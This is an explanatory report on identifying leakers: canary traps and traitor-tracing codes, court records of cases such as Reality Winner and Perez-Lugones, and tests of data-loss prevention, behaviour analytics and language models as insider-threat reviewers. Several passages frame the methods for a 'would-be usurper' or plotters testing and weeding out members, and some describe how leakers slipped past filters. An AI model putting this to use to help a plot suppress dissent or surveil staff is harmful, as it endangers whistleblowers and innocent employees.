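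Variants used to be hard to write because someone had to think of ten changes that didn't alter the meaning or look odd, and longer codes needed many more. A language model can now rephrase every sentence of a report in seconds. One design uses two paraphrasing models trained to write in slightly different ways. To hide a code such as 0110 in four sentences, the first model rewrites sentences one and four, and the second rewrites sentences two and three. A program trained to tell the two styles apart can later read the code from a leaked copy. This makes it practical to mark every routine memo instead of setting an occasional trap. Rewording may change the meaning of a legal clause or a military order, so the method suits such texts badly. The program will also sometimes misread a sentence, so the owner has to repeat the code or add error checks like those in the printer grid.

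The owner can also vary the facts. In what intelligence agencies call a barium meal test, the agency tells each suspect a different false detail and waits to see which one leaks. A would-be usurper could use this to test people before he trusts them. He might tell each of eight officers about a different imaginary budget cut, then drop the officer whose story reached the press. He loses nothing if the bait leaks, but it has to surface where he can see it. The test would miss an officer who takes her concerns quietly to a prosecutor, as well as one who would ignore a budget cut but report a coup.

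### When recipients compare copies

A canary trap is weaker if two recipients work together. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a copy marked in ten places, and the owner chose at random between two versions at each place. If they compare copies, they will find differences at about five places. They won't see the other five marks, where their copies happen to agree, so anything they publish still carries those. These five marks cut 1,000 suspects to about 31, which helps the leak hunter but doesn't identify anyone.

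Ann and Ben can also mislead the owner. They can mix their versions in 32 ways at the five places where they know their copies differ, and only two of those mixtures match their own copies. The owner has handed out 1,000 of the 1,024 possible versions, so nearly all of the other 30 match an innocent colleague's copy. A simple canary trap can therefore lead the owner to confidently accuse the wrong person.

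Since the 1990s cryptographers have designed codes that still identify at least one member of such a group. They usually assume that colluders can change the text only at places where their copies differ, because they don't know where the other marks are. Dan Boneh and James Shaw built the first fairly practical code of this kind. Its simplest form is easiest to see with four recipients. The owner chooses a large number of places in the text, sorts them into three groups, and gives out these versions:

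| Recipient | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The owner scatters the places through the document and keeps secret which group each belongs to. Only Ben's copy differs between groups 1 and 2. If Ann and Cara collude without him, they can't tell group 1 places from group 2 places, so however they mix their versions, the share of 1s will be about the same in both groups. A much higher share in group 2 is therefore evidence that Ben took part. Similarly, a jump between groups 2 and 3 points to Cara, any 1s in group 1 point to Ann, and any 0s in group 3 point to Dan. The colluders can't avoid all four signs, because if group 1 contains no 1s and group 3 contains no 0s, the share of 1s must rise from 0% to 100% between those groups.

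The drawback is the code's length, since a thousand recipients would need 999 groups, each large enough to tell a real jump from chance. Boneh and Shaw shortened the code by combining it with error-correcting codes. According to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), the shortened code's length grows in proportion to c⁴ log n, where n is the number of recipients and c is the largest number of colluders the code can handle, so doubling c makes the code 16 times as long.

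In 2003 Gábor Tardos found a much shorter code that relies on chance. For each place in the text, the owner secretly picks a probability p, usually near 0 or 1, and gives each recipient version 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the owner scores every recipient at each place where the copy has version 1. Recipients who also have version 1 gain √((1 − p)/p) points, and the others lose √(p/(1 − p)) points. If p is 0.1, a match earns 3 points and a mismatch loses a third of a point. An innocent person's score averages zero, because 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × ⅓. The colluders assembled the leaked copy from their own versions, so they match its rare ones too often, and over thousands of places at least one of them scores well above the rest. The owner accuses everyone whose score passes a fixed threshold.

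*Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) gives the number of places that the code needs, before rounding, as

m = 100c² × ln(n/η)

Here m is the number of two-way choices in the document, c the number of colluders, n the number of recipients and η the chance of accusing any innocent person at all. With 1,000 recipients, up to five colluders and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation,

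m = 100 × 25 × ln(1,000,000) = 2,500 × 13.8 ≈ 34,500

Tardos rounds the logarithm up to 14, which gives 35,000 places. The number of places needed depends far more on the number of colluders than on the number of recipients. Going from five colluders to ten would quadruple it, while going from a thousand recipients to a million would increase it by only 50%.

A usurper might care less than a court about accusing innocent people, but accepting more of that risk would not shorten the code much. Even if he accepted an even chance of accusing somebody innocent, the code would need about 19,000 places. *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) points out that no version of the code eliminates the risk. When more than c people collude, innocent recipients are still protected, but the owner may catch no one.

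Later researchers kept Tardos's formula and reduced the constant of 100. The last column of the table applies each constant to the same example.

| Result | Constant | Places needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original code | 100 | about 34,500 |
| The same code with a tighter proof | 85 | about 29,400 |
| Škorić and colleagues | about 20 | about 6,900 |
| Symmetric scoring, for large c | 4.93 | about 1,700 |
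| Lower limit for any code, for large c | 2 | about 690 |

The third row comes from *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, in which Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues estimated that a code about a fifth as long as the original would achieve typical error rates. Part of the reduction comes from accepting a higher chance of missing the guilty. That suits a film distributor, who can tolerate missing some pirates, better than a leak hunter with a single leaked document. Symmetric scoring also uses the places where the leaked copy has version 0, which the original scores ignore. The last two constants come from *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013), which reported that no practical scheme was known to reach the lower limit. By 2019, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes*, better scoring methods had reached it. Both constants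 hold only as c grows large, so a real code for five colluders would be longer than the table suggests.

Even the shortest of these codes is too long for most documents. If an author can hide one two-way choice in every ten words, 690 choices take 6,900 words, and Tardos's original 35,000 would take 350,000, which is longer than most novels. Films have room for such codes because every frame has many places to hide a mark. A two-page memo has room for about a hundred choices, which is plenty to catch one careless leaker but too few to give this kind of guarantee against five who cooperate. The memo's owner has to rely on recipients being afraid to approach one another. Before Ann can compare copies with Ben, she has to tell him that she is thinking of leaking, and he may report her.

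### Disclosures that marks cannot reach

Every mark identifies a copy, so it can mislead a leak hunter when the copy has changed hands. If Ben forwards his version of a memo to three colleagues, all four have copies with his mark, and a thief who takes the memo from his desk and leaks it can get him blamed. A fair investigator has to treat the mark as a reason to look at Ben, then check whether he had the opportunity to leak the memo and any contact with the recipient.

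If an insider describes a document from memory, investigators have no spacing, look-alike characters or printer dots to examine. A reporter's summary also loses most of the planted wording. Only facts that differ between copies survive retelling, and they are hard to use in a real plot. The plotters can give each officer a different imaginary budget cut, but not a different date for the coup, because the officers have to act together. They could vary only details that nobody needs, and members who talk to each other might notice the differences and realize that their leaders are testing them.

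Marks are also useless if the organization never gets the leaked copy back. An editor can confirm that the document is genuine and publish the story without reproducing a page. But she may have to check it with somebody, and if she sends the organization a copy for comment, she hands over the marks too. An inspector or a legislative committee can do the same by attaching the original to a request for an explanation. If the recipient keeps the document private, the leak hunter has only the story's content to go on and must use the organization's records to work out who knew it.

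## Court records: how logs and messages identified leakers

Organizations seldom explain how they caught a leaker, but American prosecutors often have to. Before a judge issues a warrant, an FBI agent normally swears an affidavit setting out the evidence, and many of these affidavits later become public. They describe how investigators traced a leaked document to a suspect, often by checking who had opened or printed it.

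### How logs shrink a list of suspects

Suppose that 1,000 employees can use a database, and that 10% of them have opened any given file. When one file leaks, the access log clears about 900 people and leaves the leaker among about 100 innocent colleagues. If the same person leaks a second file, only about ten of those colleagues will have opened that one too. After a third leak, about one innocent person remains. For N employees, m leaked files and a fraction f who open each file, the expected number of innocent people left is about

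N × f^m

On average, one innocent person would also have opened all three files, but the actual number could be none or several. An investigator who picked at random from everyone who had opened all three would choose the leaker about 63% of the time. After a fourth leak, this would rise to about 95%. Someone who leaks once is therefore harder to identify than someone who leaks every month.

The estimate assumes that people choose their files independently, which is rarely true in an office. Suppose all the leaks concern one country, and 50 of the 1,000 employees work on that country and have opened 90% of the files about it. The other 950 have opened about 6%, so the average is still roughly 10%. After three leaks, about 36 innocent members of the country team remain on the list, and it would take 37 leaks to reduce that number to one.

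Investigators must also have a complete log and know exactly which files leaked and that one person leaked them all. If the leaker opened three files and the log had a 90% chance of recording each opening, there would be a 27% chance that it missed at least one. An investigator who considered only people recorded as opening all three files would then rule out the leaker and suspect only innocent people.

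Logs would be least useful to plotters who all need to read the same plan. In that case f is 1, and all 52 members remain suspects however often one of them leaks. To narrow the list, the leaders would have to give members different files or find other evidence, such as contact with a reporter.

### Reality Winner

Winner, a 25-year-old contractor at an NSA facility in Georgia, leaked only once, but very few people had handled the document in the same way. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, by the FBI agent Garrick (2017), describes how investigators found her. On May 9, 2017, less than three months after starting the job, she printed a top secret intelligence report, and a few days later she mailed it to The Intercept. The report described Russian military intelligence's hacking of a company that supplied voting software.

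On May 30 the outlet contacted the agency about its coming story and gave it a copy of the report. The agency noticed that the pages appeared to be folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. It checked its records and found that six people had printed the report. A search of their desk computers found email contact with the outlet only on Winner's. The agency alerted the FBI on June 1. Two days later Garrick spoke to Winner at her home, and she admitted printing the report, taking it out of the office and mailing it.

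Winner's email contact with the outlet was persuasive evidence because such contact is rare. If one employee in 500 had written to the outlet, the chance that any of five innocent colleagues had done so would be only about 1%. But the emails dated from March, well before the leak, and apparently concerned a podcast transcript. They helped identify her but were not part of the disclosure. According to a separate search-warrant affidavit quoted in *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, the logs also showed that Winner found the report by searching for particular terms on the day she printed it, and that she printed no other intelligence report that month.

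The public record doesn't show that yellow printer dots gave Reality Winner away, though many people believe they did. *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner* (Hackett, 2017) explains that outside experts decoded the dots from the scan that The Intercept published. They found a printer's serial number and the date May 9, which matches Garrick's account. Winner had already confessed by the time the scan appeared on June 5. The agency could have read the dots in the copy it received on May 30, but Garrick never mentions them, and the print records had already reduced the suspects to six.

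The Intercept showed the agency the document before publishing its article, which gave investigators an early start. They identified a suspect before the article came out, but this did not stop publication. According to Nextgov's *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner* (2017), the Justice Department announced the arrest about an hour after the article appeared.

The report exposed a foreign attack rather than misconduct by the agency, so leaking it doesn't fit the usual idea of whistleblowing. But Peter Sterne of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told Poynter (2017) that the report concerned a matter of public interest.

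### Five contrasting cases

Logs helped catch Winner quickly, but they mattered less, or took longer to produce a result, in several other cases.

| Person | When investigators had the name | Where the information was by then | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Winner | About three weeks after she mailed the report | With a news outlet, unpublished | Pleaded guilty in 2018; sentenced to 63 months; released early in 2021 |
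| Edward Snowden | At most four days after the first article | Published | Charged in 2013; never tried |
| Joshua Schulte | About 11 months after he copied the files | Published | Convicted in 2022; sentenced to 40 years in 2024 |
| Jack Teixeira | More than a year after his first posts | Circulating worldwide | Pleaded guilty in 2024; sentenced to 15 years |
| Nathan Laatsch | Before he handed over any documents | Under FBI control | Pleaded guilty in August 2026; sentencing due in January 2027 |
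| Aurelio Perez-Lugones | At most six weeks after the first article | Partly published | Indicted in January 2026 |

**Edward Snowden.** Snowden's case was a poor test of tracing because he wanted people to know who he was. The first article based on his NSA documents appeared on June 5, 2013, and he named himself on June 9. Officials had reportedly begun looking for him earlier, when he failed to return to work. The logs mattered more for working out what he had taken, but they were not enough to settle it. The Hawaii office where he worked hadn't yet installed the agency's newest monitoring software, and he had been a systems administrator, a job that routinely involves moving other people's files. Official estimates ran as high as about 1.7 million documents, a figure he disputes.

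Some of the documents Edward Snowden leaked revealed the mass collection of Americans' phone records, which a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 had never been authorized by Congress. Others described spying on foreign targets that no American court has found unlawful. Better logs would have helped the NSA reconstruct both disclosures equally well.

**Joshua Schulte.** Schulte, a CIA programmer who had fallen out with his colleagues and managers, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in April 2016. The tools were legitimate secrets. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. Its internal review found that the computers holding the tools had no monitoring of user activity and only weak audit records, and that staff shared administrator passwords. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet,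 the agency might still not have known.

The FBI nevertheless searched Schulte's home within about a week of publication, but proving the case took much longer. Prosecutors had to reconstruct his actions from the remaining traces. They argued that he had restored the system to an earlier state in which he still had administrator rights, copied a backup, reversed the change and deleted logs. His lawyers replied that the network was so insecure that someone else could have done it, and pointed to a colleague whom the CIA had put on leave for failing to cooperate with the investigation. In 2020 the first jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to investigators but couldn't agree on the main charges. In July 2022, more than five years after the search, a second jury convicted him on all nine counts it considered.

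Much of that delay came from the standard of proof in a criminal trial, which would not hold up a would-be usurper.

**Jack Teixeira.** The Air National Guard had both computer records and warnings from staff about Teixeira, an airman who maintained communications systems at a base in Massachusetts. From early 2022 he shared classified information, much of it later about the war in Ukraine, with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He did this to show off rather than to report wrongdoing. In September 2022 a superior saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put them in his pocket, and told him to stop. In October his superiors noted that he was asking suspiciously detailed questions at a briefing. In January 2023 one of them saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job, but he kept his access throughout.

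The Air Force's inspector general concluded that some members of the unit knew enough to report him but deliberately held back, partly because they feared security officials would overreact. The unit also had no controls on what the night shift printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

Access logs help catch a leaker only when a person or program examines them, and investigators used Teixeira's only after newspapers reported the leak on April 6, 2023. Another Discord user described the person who had posted the documents, and investigators got Teixeira's name and address from the company's billing records. Access records then showed that he had opened one of the leaked documents about a day before another user reposted its contents. The FBI arrested him on April 13, a week after the newspaper reports and more than a year after he began posting.

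**Nathan Laatsch.** Laatsch worked in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where his job included monitoring the agency's systems for people trying to give away secrets, as he later did. In March 2025 the FBI learned of an email offering secrets to a friendly foreign government. The writer found the Trump administration's recent actions "extremely disturbing" (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). According to Law & Crime, he also claimed to know intimately how the DIA tracked its users. To prove he was genuine, he attached photographs of his work badges with the identifying details covered, but other information in the pictures helped investigators find him.

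An FBI agent then posed as a representative of the foreign government. Over about three days in late April, Laatsch copied classified material by hand at his desk and took the notes out, hiding some in his socks, according to ClearanceJobs. Copying by hand avoided a print record, but the FBI was already watching him. Belmore (2026), in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*, reports that Laatsch left a thumb drive in a park on May 1 and a week later asked for foreign citizenship in return for continuing. The FBI arrested him on May 29, and no foreign government received the material.

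This was attempted espionage, although his anger at the government resembled that of some leakers. His expertise helped him get information past the office computers, but not find a recipient he could trust. The investigation began with a tip about his email, so the case doesn't show whether his own division's software would have detected him.

### Perez-Lugones and the search of a reporter's home

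The case against Aurelio Perez-Lugones shows how much detail a modern print record can contain. On January 22, 2026, a grand jury indicted Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator who worked for a government contractor in Maryland, on five counts of transmitting national defence information and one of retaining it. The account that follows is the government's, and an indictment is not proof. Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026), in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*, reported that he had not yet entered a plea and that, according to prosecutors, he had admitted mishandling classified information and said he was angry about recent government activity.

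The main account is *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, by the FBI agent Johnson (2026), which has the original criminal complaint attached. On October 28, 2025, Perez-Lugones allegedly opened a top secret report about a foreign country, which his job gave him no reason to read. He took screenshots, pasted them into a blank Word document with a default name, and printed it. The print log would therefore have shown a harmless title, but his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages, which showed the secret report.

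One of the copies also matched a published article unusually closely. The report ended with four bullet points, and Perez-Lugones had cropped his screenshot so that one was illegible. Three days later, a Washington Post article quoted only the other three. The reporters could have omitted the fourth for editorial reasons, so the match isn't proof. But it is much stronger evidence than an access log entry, because many people might have opened the report, while the crop distinguished his copy from the complete version, like an accidental canary trap.

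By December 12 the FBI was following Perez-Lugones from six in the morning until ten at night, and five days later it added round-the-clock cameras outside his home. By then the Post had published three of the five articles that Johnson links to him. The other two came out on January 6 and January 9, the last of them the day after his arrest. Identifying the suspect and watching him for weeks had not blocked the leak. Johnson says agents saw no meeting between him and the reporter, and concludes that the documents were sent electronically. The agents may have let him keep working so they could gather evidence. That would make little sense for plotters protecting a single secret.

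On January 8 FBI agents stopped Perez-Lugones as he arrived home. He agreed to an interview and unlocked his phone, where they found Signal messages with the reporter, Hannah Natanson. Signal had encrypted the messages in transit, but the agents could read them on the unlocked phone. The messages were set to disappear after a day, so most of the earlier ones had apparently gone.

In September, a month before the first alleged leak, Perez-Lugones passed online courses on handling classified information and on unauthorized disclosure. According to the indictment, after sending one document he wrote that he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone started asking questions, which suggests that he was also trying to judge the risk for himself. A covert investigation can help catch a source who has already begun leaking, but it cannot deter him, because he sees no sign of it and wrongly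 assumes he is safe.

Six days after the arrest, agents searched Natanson's home. The items they took included a phone, two laptops, a recorder, a portable hard drive and a smartwatch, according to The Independent's *Pentagon contractor indicted in leak case*. The government didn't accuse her or the Post of a crime. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by January 23 she hadn't confirmed that Perez-Lugones was a source. A magistrate judge had temporarily barred the government from examining the devices while the Post challenged the seizure.

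Perez-Lugones was already in jail, so the FBI did not need the search to identify him. Johnson wanted evidence against him and any unpublished secrets still on the devices. But Natanson had written in December that hundreds of government employees and contractors had contacted her through Signal, some of them presumably to report misconduct. Her phone could expose people whose employers had no reason to suspect them and whose office logs might contain nothing unusual. Even if the court never allows investigators to read their messages, those people have learned that their safety depends on her devices as well as their own. The *Post* said in a statement that the seizure "chills speech".

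### Former employees and named sources

Office surveillance does little to restrain someone who has already left the office. Courtney Williams worked for a special military unit at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, until 2016. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Fox (2026) alleges that Williams gave a journalist classified details of the unit's methods between 2022 and 2025. He published them in August 2025 in an article and a book that both named her, so nobody had to trace the source. The article also included her complaints of mistreatment in the unit, so her disclosure was partly whistleblowing in the ordinary sense, even if the government is right about the classified details.

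Fox used phone records to reconstruct the relationship. They showed calls of more than two hours as far back as January 2022, and about 180 text messages. Such records prove contact but don't show what people said on a call. In a text on the day of publication, Williams told the journalist that she was concerned about how much classified information had come out and had thought some of what she told him was only for background. These are allegations in a complaint filed in April 2026, but they point to a gap in monitoring, since an employer's logs stop on the day someone leaves.

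### Why court files cannot give the chance of being caught

These cases don't show how often leakers get caught, because court files include only people whom investigators found and prosecutors chose to charge. The rate is the number of leakers identified divided by the number of all leakers, and the files supply only part of the first number. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026), the Justice Department charged eight people over disclosures to the press during Trump's first term. Court records can't show whether those eight were 10% of 80 people who made such disclosures or 0.1% of 8,000.

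The cases also probably overrepresent careless people. Winner had contacted the outlet from her work computer, Teixeira used an account with his own billing details, and Laatsch sent pictures of his badges. Someone who described a document from memory to a reporter she already knew might never appear in an affidavit. The delays in the table have a similar bias, because a leaker who stays hidden for thirty years isn't in it. Research on insiders generally has the same problem. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders turned against their organizations after joining, but people who joined with hostile plans may simply have been better at hiding them.

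Other identified leakers don't appear in court files because their employers dismissed them quietly or feared that a trial would reveal more secrets. Innocent employees who were suspected and later cleared are mostly absent too, so the files can't show how often a log points to the wrong person. The files also don't fully describe investigators' methods. Garrick stated that his affidavit was meant only to justify an arrest and did not include everything he knew. An agency with a secret way of tracing documents would have good reason to let prosecutors rely on the print log instead.

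Potential sources also see a distorted sample. Prosecutors announce successful leak hunts but not failed ones, and after the Perez-Lugones indictment an FBI official promised to "immediately identify" anyone who disclosed classified information. This could make people overestimate q, the chance of being identified, and so stay silent. But they can also read stories based on anonymous officials every day and notice that arrests seldom follow. Estimating q would require taking a complete set of leaks, including those whose source was never found, and counting how many leakers were correctly identified.

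## Tests of tools that try to pick out leakers in advance

Some software is meant to stop a disclosure, or identify the person about to make one, before anything reaches an outsider. Its testers plant the culprits and know who they are, so the tests don't have the gaps that court files have.

### How data-loss prevention recognizes protected content

The simplest data-loss prevention software searches emails, uploads, print jobs and files copied to memory sticks for text patterns, such as a "top secret" heading or a 16-digit card number. The last digit of a card number is calculated from the others, so the software can ignore most random 16-digit strings. Pattern matching takes little computing power, but an employee can get a document past it by deleting the heading.

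Fingerprinting protects particular documents. The software runs each one through a hash function, which turns data into a short string of characters, and stores the result. An outgoing file with the same hash is almost certainly the same file. But changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, so the software may also hash short overlapping runs of words. A 500-word memo contains 493 runs of eight words (words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9, and so on). If someone pastes 100 consecutive words of it into an email, 93 of those runs reappear and the software can hold the message back, but a paraphrase reproduces almost none of them.

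A classifier is a program that learns from examples of protected and ordinary documents, then estimates how likely a new document is to be the protected kind. It can catch paraphrases and documents nobody has fingerprinted. It also makes more mistakes, because a press release about a merger looks a lot like a secret merger plan.

These checks can work only if the content passes through the employer's equipment in a readable form. Nathan Laatsch's handwritten notes did not, and the screenshots that Aurelio Perez-Lugones allegedly pasted into a blank document would have got past any filter that couldn't read text inside images.

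### How behaviour analytics scores a person's day

Behaviour analytics looks for unusual conduct instead of protected content. Suppose an analyst opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 10. If she opens 90 files today, her score is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5, which is high enough to raise an alert. If she opens 55, her score is 1.5, which is too low to raise one. Real systems combine many such scores, for behaviour such as working hours, printing and new email contacts, and often compare each person with colleagues in similar jobs as well as with her own past.

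Counting files can expose bulk theft, but not the theft of one important document. Google has therefore used a system since 2018 that scores each access separately, which Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe in *Facade*. One neural network turns facts about the employee, such as her team, her projects and the people she meets, into a list of numbers. Another turns the record of who has opened the document before into a second list. Training pushes the two lists close together for accesses that happened and apart for artificial ones, so Google needed no examples of real insider attacks. The further apart the lists are for a new access, the more suspicious the system rates it. Facade then discards an alert if enough people with similar co-workers opened similar material, on the assumption that they had a shared business reason.

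This method can catch insiders who stray outside their usual work, as Reality Winner did when she searched for a report unrelated to the other documents she printed. It is poorly suited to finding leakers within a plot, because a member who discloses a plan she helped write would have needed to open it anyway, and her access would look normal.

A language model can also score an employee's day by how unexpected it is. Software writes out the day's activity as text, and the model, trained on the days of harmless employees, tries to predict each next word. The score is an average over all the words, in which a word the model gave a 50% chance counts as 0.69 and one it gave a 1% chance counts as 4.6. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that such a score partly reflects who the employee is, because the text also includes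 organizational details and simulated personality traits. When every word counted, a day of misuse scored higher than one of the same person's ordinary days 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When only the words describing the person's actions counted, this rose to 85%. An employee can therefore look suspicious just because she is unlike the people in the training data.

### What language models add

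Older software usually tracks an email's sender, time and size, while a language model can also analyze its text. In *DMFI* (2025), Kong, Liu and colleagues used one model to score the content of emails and web pages and another to score a summary of the day's actions. A small network then combined the scores. In their worked example, an employee logs on in the middle of the night, connects a storage device and visits wikileaks.org. On simulated office logs, the content model alone wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless days, and the actions model alone wrongly flagged 1.9%. Combined, they wrongly flagged 0.9% and caught 93% of the harmful days.

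Combining weak signals helps identify leakers because the odds multiply. Suppose five employees in 10,000 are leakers, and each of four signals, such as disgruntled messages or late evenings, is three times as common among leakers as among other staff. An employee who shows one signal has about a 0.15% chance of being a leaker. Showing all four multiplies the odds by 81, which raises the chance to about 4%. This works only if the signals are independent. If a divorce explains all four, they provide little more evidence together than one would alone.

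### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

Even a very accurate detector struggles when leakers are rare. Suppose that it screens those 10,000 employees once, catches 90% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag four or five leakers and about 100 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 23 is a leaker. If b is the base rate (the share of leakers among all the people screened), r the share of leakers flagged and f the share of innocent people flagged, the share of flagged people who are leakers is

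br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Precision is the share of flagged people who are leakers, and recall is the share of leakers who are flagged. In a workforce of 10,000 with five leakers, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only half a leaker to the list on average. With recall at 90%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045% for half of the people flagged to be leakers.

The same problem undermines polygraph screening. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2002) considers a sensitive and a lenient setting for the test at a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

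| Screening test | Guilty people | Guilty people caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 5 | 4 or 5 | about 100 | about 1 in 23 |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 10 | 8 | about 1,600 | about 1 in 200 |
| Polygraph, lenient setting | 10 | 2 | about 40 | about 1 in 21 |

The polygraph figures assume that no spy uses countermeasures, such as deliberately changing their breathing. *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies' news release, advised the government not to rely on the polygraph to screen employees. It accepted that the test can tell lies from truth well above chance when the questions concern a known event. That makes a polygraph more useful after a leak, when an examiner can ask about a particular document. The full report, the National Research Council's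 *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), explains that screening questions must be generic, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorized. An honest employee may not know whether a remark to her husband counts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department later required a specific reason for most tests, which cut the number of employees subject to them from over 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

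Software makes the problem worse by repeating the test every day. With a false alarm rate of 1% a day, 10,000 employees produce about 100 false alarms daily. If these were random, 92% of innocent employees would trigger at least one in a working year of 250 days. In practice, many would come from the same people, such as those who work odd hours or have unusual jobs.

Google accepted that its tool, Facade, would miss more attackers in exchange for fewer false alarms. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that a false alarm rate of 0.1% on 10 million daily events would produce 10,000 alerts a day. They report that Facade can find attackers while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.01% of users a day. In a workforce of 100,000, that is about ten people, which matches the limit they had set of ten investigations a day. An employer with 10,000 staff would still get up to one false alarm a day, or about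 250 a year, to find at most five leakers. This is the most realistic of these tests because the team mixed simulated attacks into records of real activity at Google. But Google tested its own product, and simulated attackers may be easier to spot than a careful employee.

The base rate might be higher in a plot than in an agency, because a planned coup gives people more reason to speak than routine secrets do. If a detector as accurate as the one in the first example screened the earlier circle of 52 people once a year, with a leak rate of 1% a year, it would flag on average about half a leaker and half a loyal member each time. A flag would therefore be right nearly half the time. Acting on a flag would still be risky, because dismissing a loyal member could turn her into a leaker.

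### What a second review changes, and what it costs

Employers rarely act on a flag alone, and an analyst reviews each case. If the review in the first example keeps 90% of the flagged leakers and clears 95% of the flagged innocent people, about four leakers and five innocent people remain. Nearly half of the remaining suspects are leakers, but the review has lowered the share of all leakers caught from 90% to 81%.

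The improvement depends on the review using new evidence, because an analyst who rereads the log that triggered the alert may repeat the software's mistake. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation*, tested a rule that required several kinds of evidence before confirming a suspect. In a simulated organization with eight malicious insiders, simpler versions of the system confirmed an average of 34 or 49 false alarms per run, and the rule cut this to 0.2 or fewer. The rule also slowed confirmation, which matters if the suspect can reveal everything in one conversation. The task was easier than in a real workplace, because the software received signals of intent drawn from the simulated employees' explicit goals and plans, which no employer could obtain.

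A detector's explanation for its flags may not add evidence either. Angdembay examined five internal features offered as the explanation for one detector's flags. In one analysis, the features were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misuse, all from two people. In another, removing them affected the detector's predictions no more on days of misuse than on ordinary days.

If each of the 105 flagged people has 100,000 words of messages and logs, an analyst reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours per person, or about 700 hours in all. At an assumed price of $5 per million words, a language model could read the same material for about $50. It could read the files of all 10,000 employees for $5,000, so the employer could skip the first stage. The model's accusations could still be wrong, so a cautious employer would pay people to check them. A usurper might not, because each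 reviewer would be one more person in on the plot.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) is the closest test of language models as reviewers. Flynt simulated 51 days at a company and gave ten models 2,904 records, of which 96.4% were noise. The company had three problem employees. Jordan carelessly left a password or similar credential in a description of some code. Tasha became resentful, wrote passive-aggressive messages, logged in at odd hours and read other departments' work. Jax stole data over several days and phoned a colleague to trick him into giving up his login details. The main results cover only Tasha and Jax, because the procedure required at least two warning signs and Jordan showed one.

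Each model first went through the records a week at a time and picked out people for closer examination, a step called triage. It then read each suspect's full record and gave a verdict. Eight of the ten models picked out Tasha, Jax and Chris, who was innocent, at triage. All ten correctly identified Tasha and Jax in their verdicts, but only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris. Both detected that the suspicious session on his account used a different kind of device while his normal work continued elsewhere. The other eight connected the session to Jax's call but still labelled Chris suspicious or a likely threat.

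Llama 3.3 flagged by far the most innocent people in triage, picking out 39 of them alongside Tasha and Jax. Flynt considers this disqualifying because a system that examines almost everyone isn't really detecting anything. But the model cleared 38 of the 39 at its verdict stage, so false positives in triage may matter less than Flynt suggests if software does the reviewing at almost no cost. Clearing someone like Chris, whose record looks bad for an innocent reason, is harder, and most of the models failed to do it.

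The test is too small to show how any of them would perform across a large workforce. The company had only 48 innocent employees in the period that Flynt used to measure false alarms. A model that wrongly flags 6% of innocent employees would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 48, but in a workforce of 10,000 it would wrongly flag about 600. The records also contained helpful labels that real logs seldom include. Some marked a login as coming from an unusual address, and the record of the last step of Jax's theft included the date of the first.

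### The CERT dataset and other simulated logs

Most research relies on simulated records because employers don't publish real ones. The usual choice is Carnegie Mellon University's CERT dataset, which has several versions. One has over 32 million records of logins, emails, files, web pages and storage devices for 1,000 imaginary employees from January 2010 to May 2011. Only 7,323 of those records come from insider misconduct. A larger version has 2,000 employees, 99 of whom leak data, steal intellectual property or commit sabotage. The dataset also includes a personality test for each employee, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020).

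CERT's harmless employees are too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators generated the employees' activity by random sampling, whereas real staff change projects, cover for colleagues and do odd things for good reasons. A detector tested on CERT may therefore produce far more false alarms in a real office. Flynt cites evidence from *Chimera*, a more varied simulation. Existing detectors average an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on *Chimera*'s data. CERT also contains no workplace chat, and its text is a poor test of whether a detector can read for meaning. In the example from Kong and colleagues, the supposed content of the WikiLeaks page is "spy bait bait distort evade", which a program could flag by looking for alarming words.

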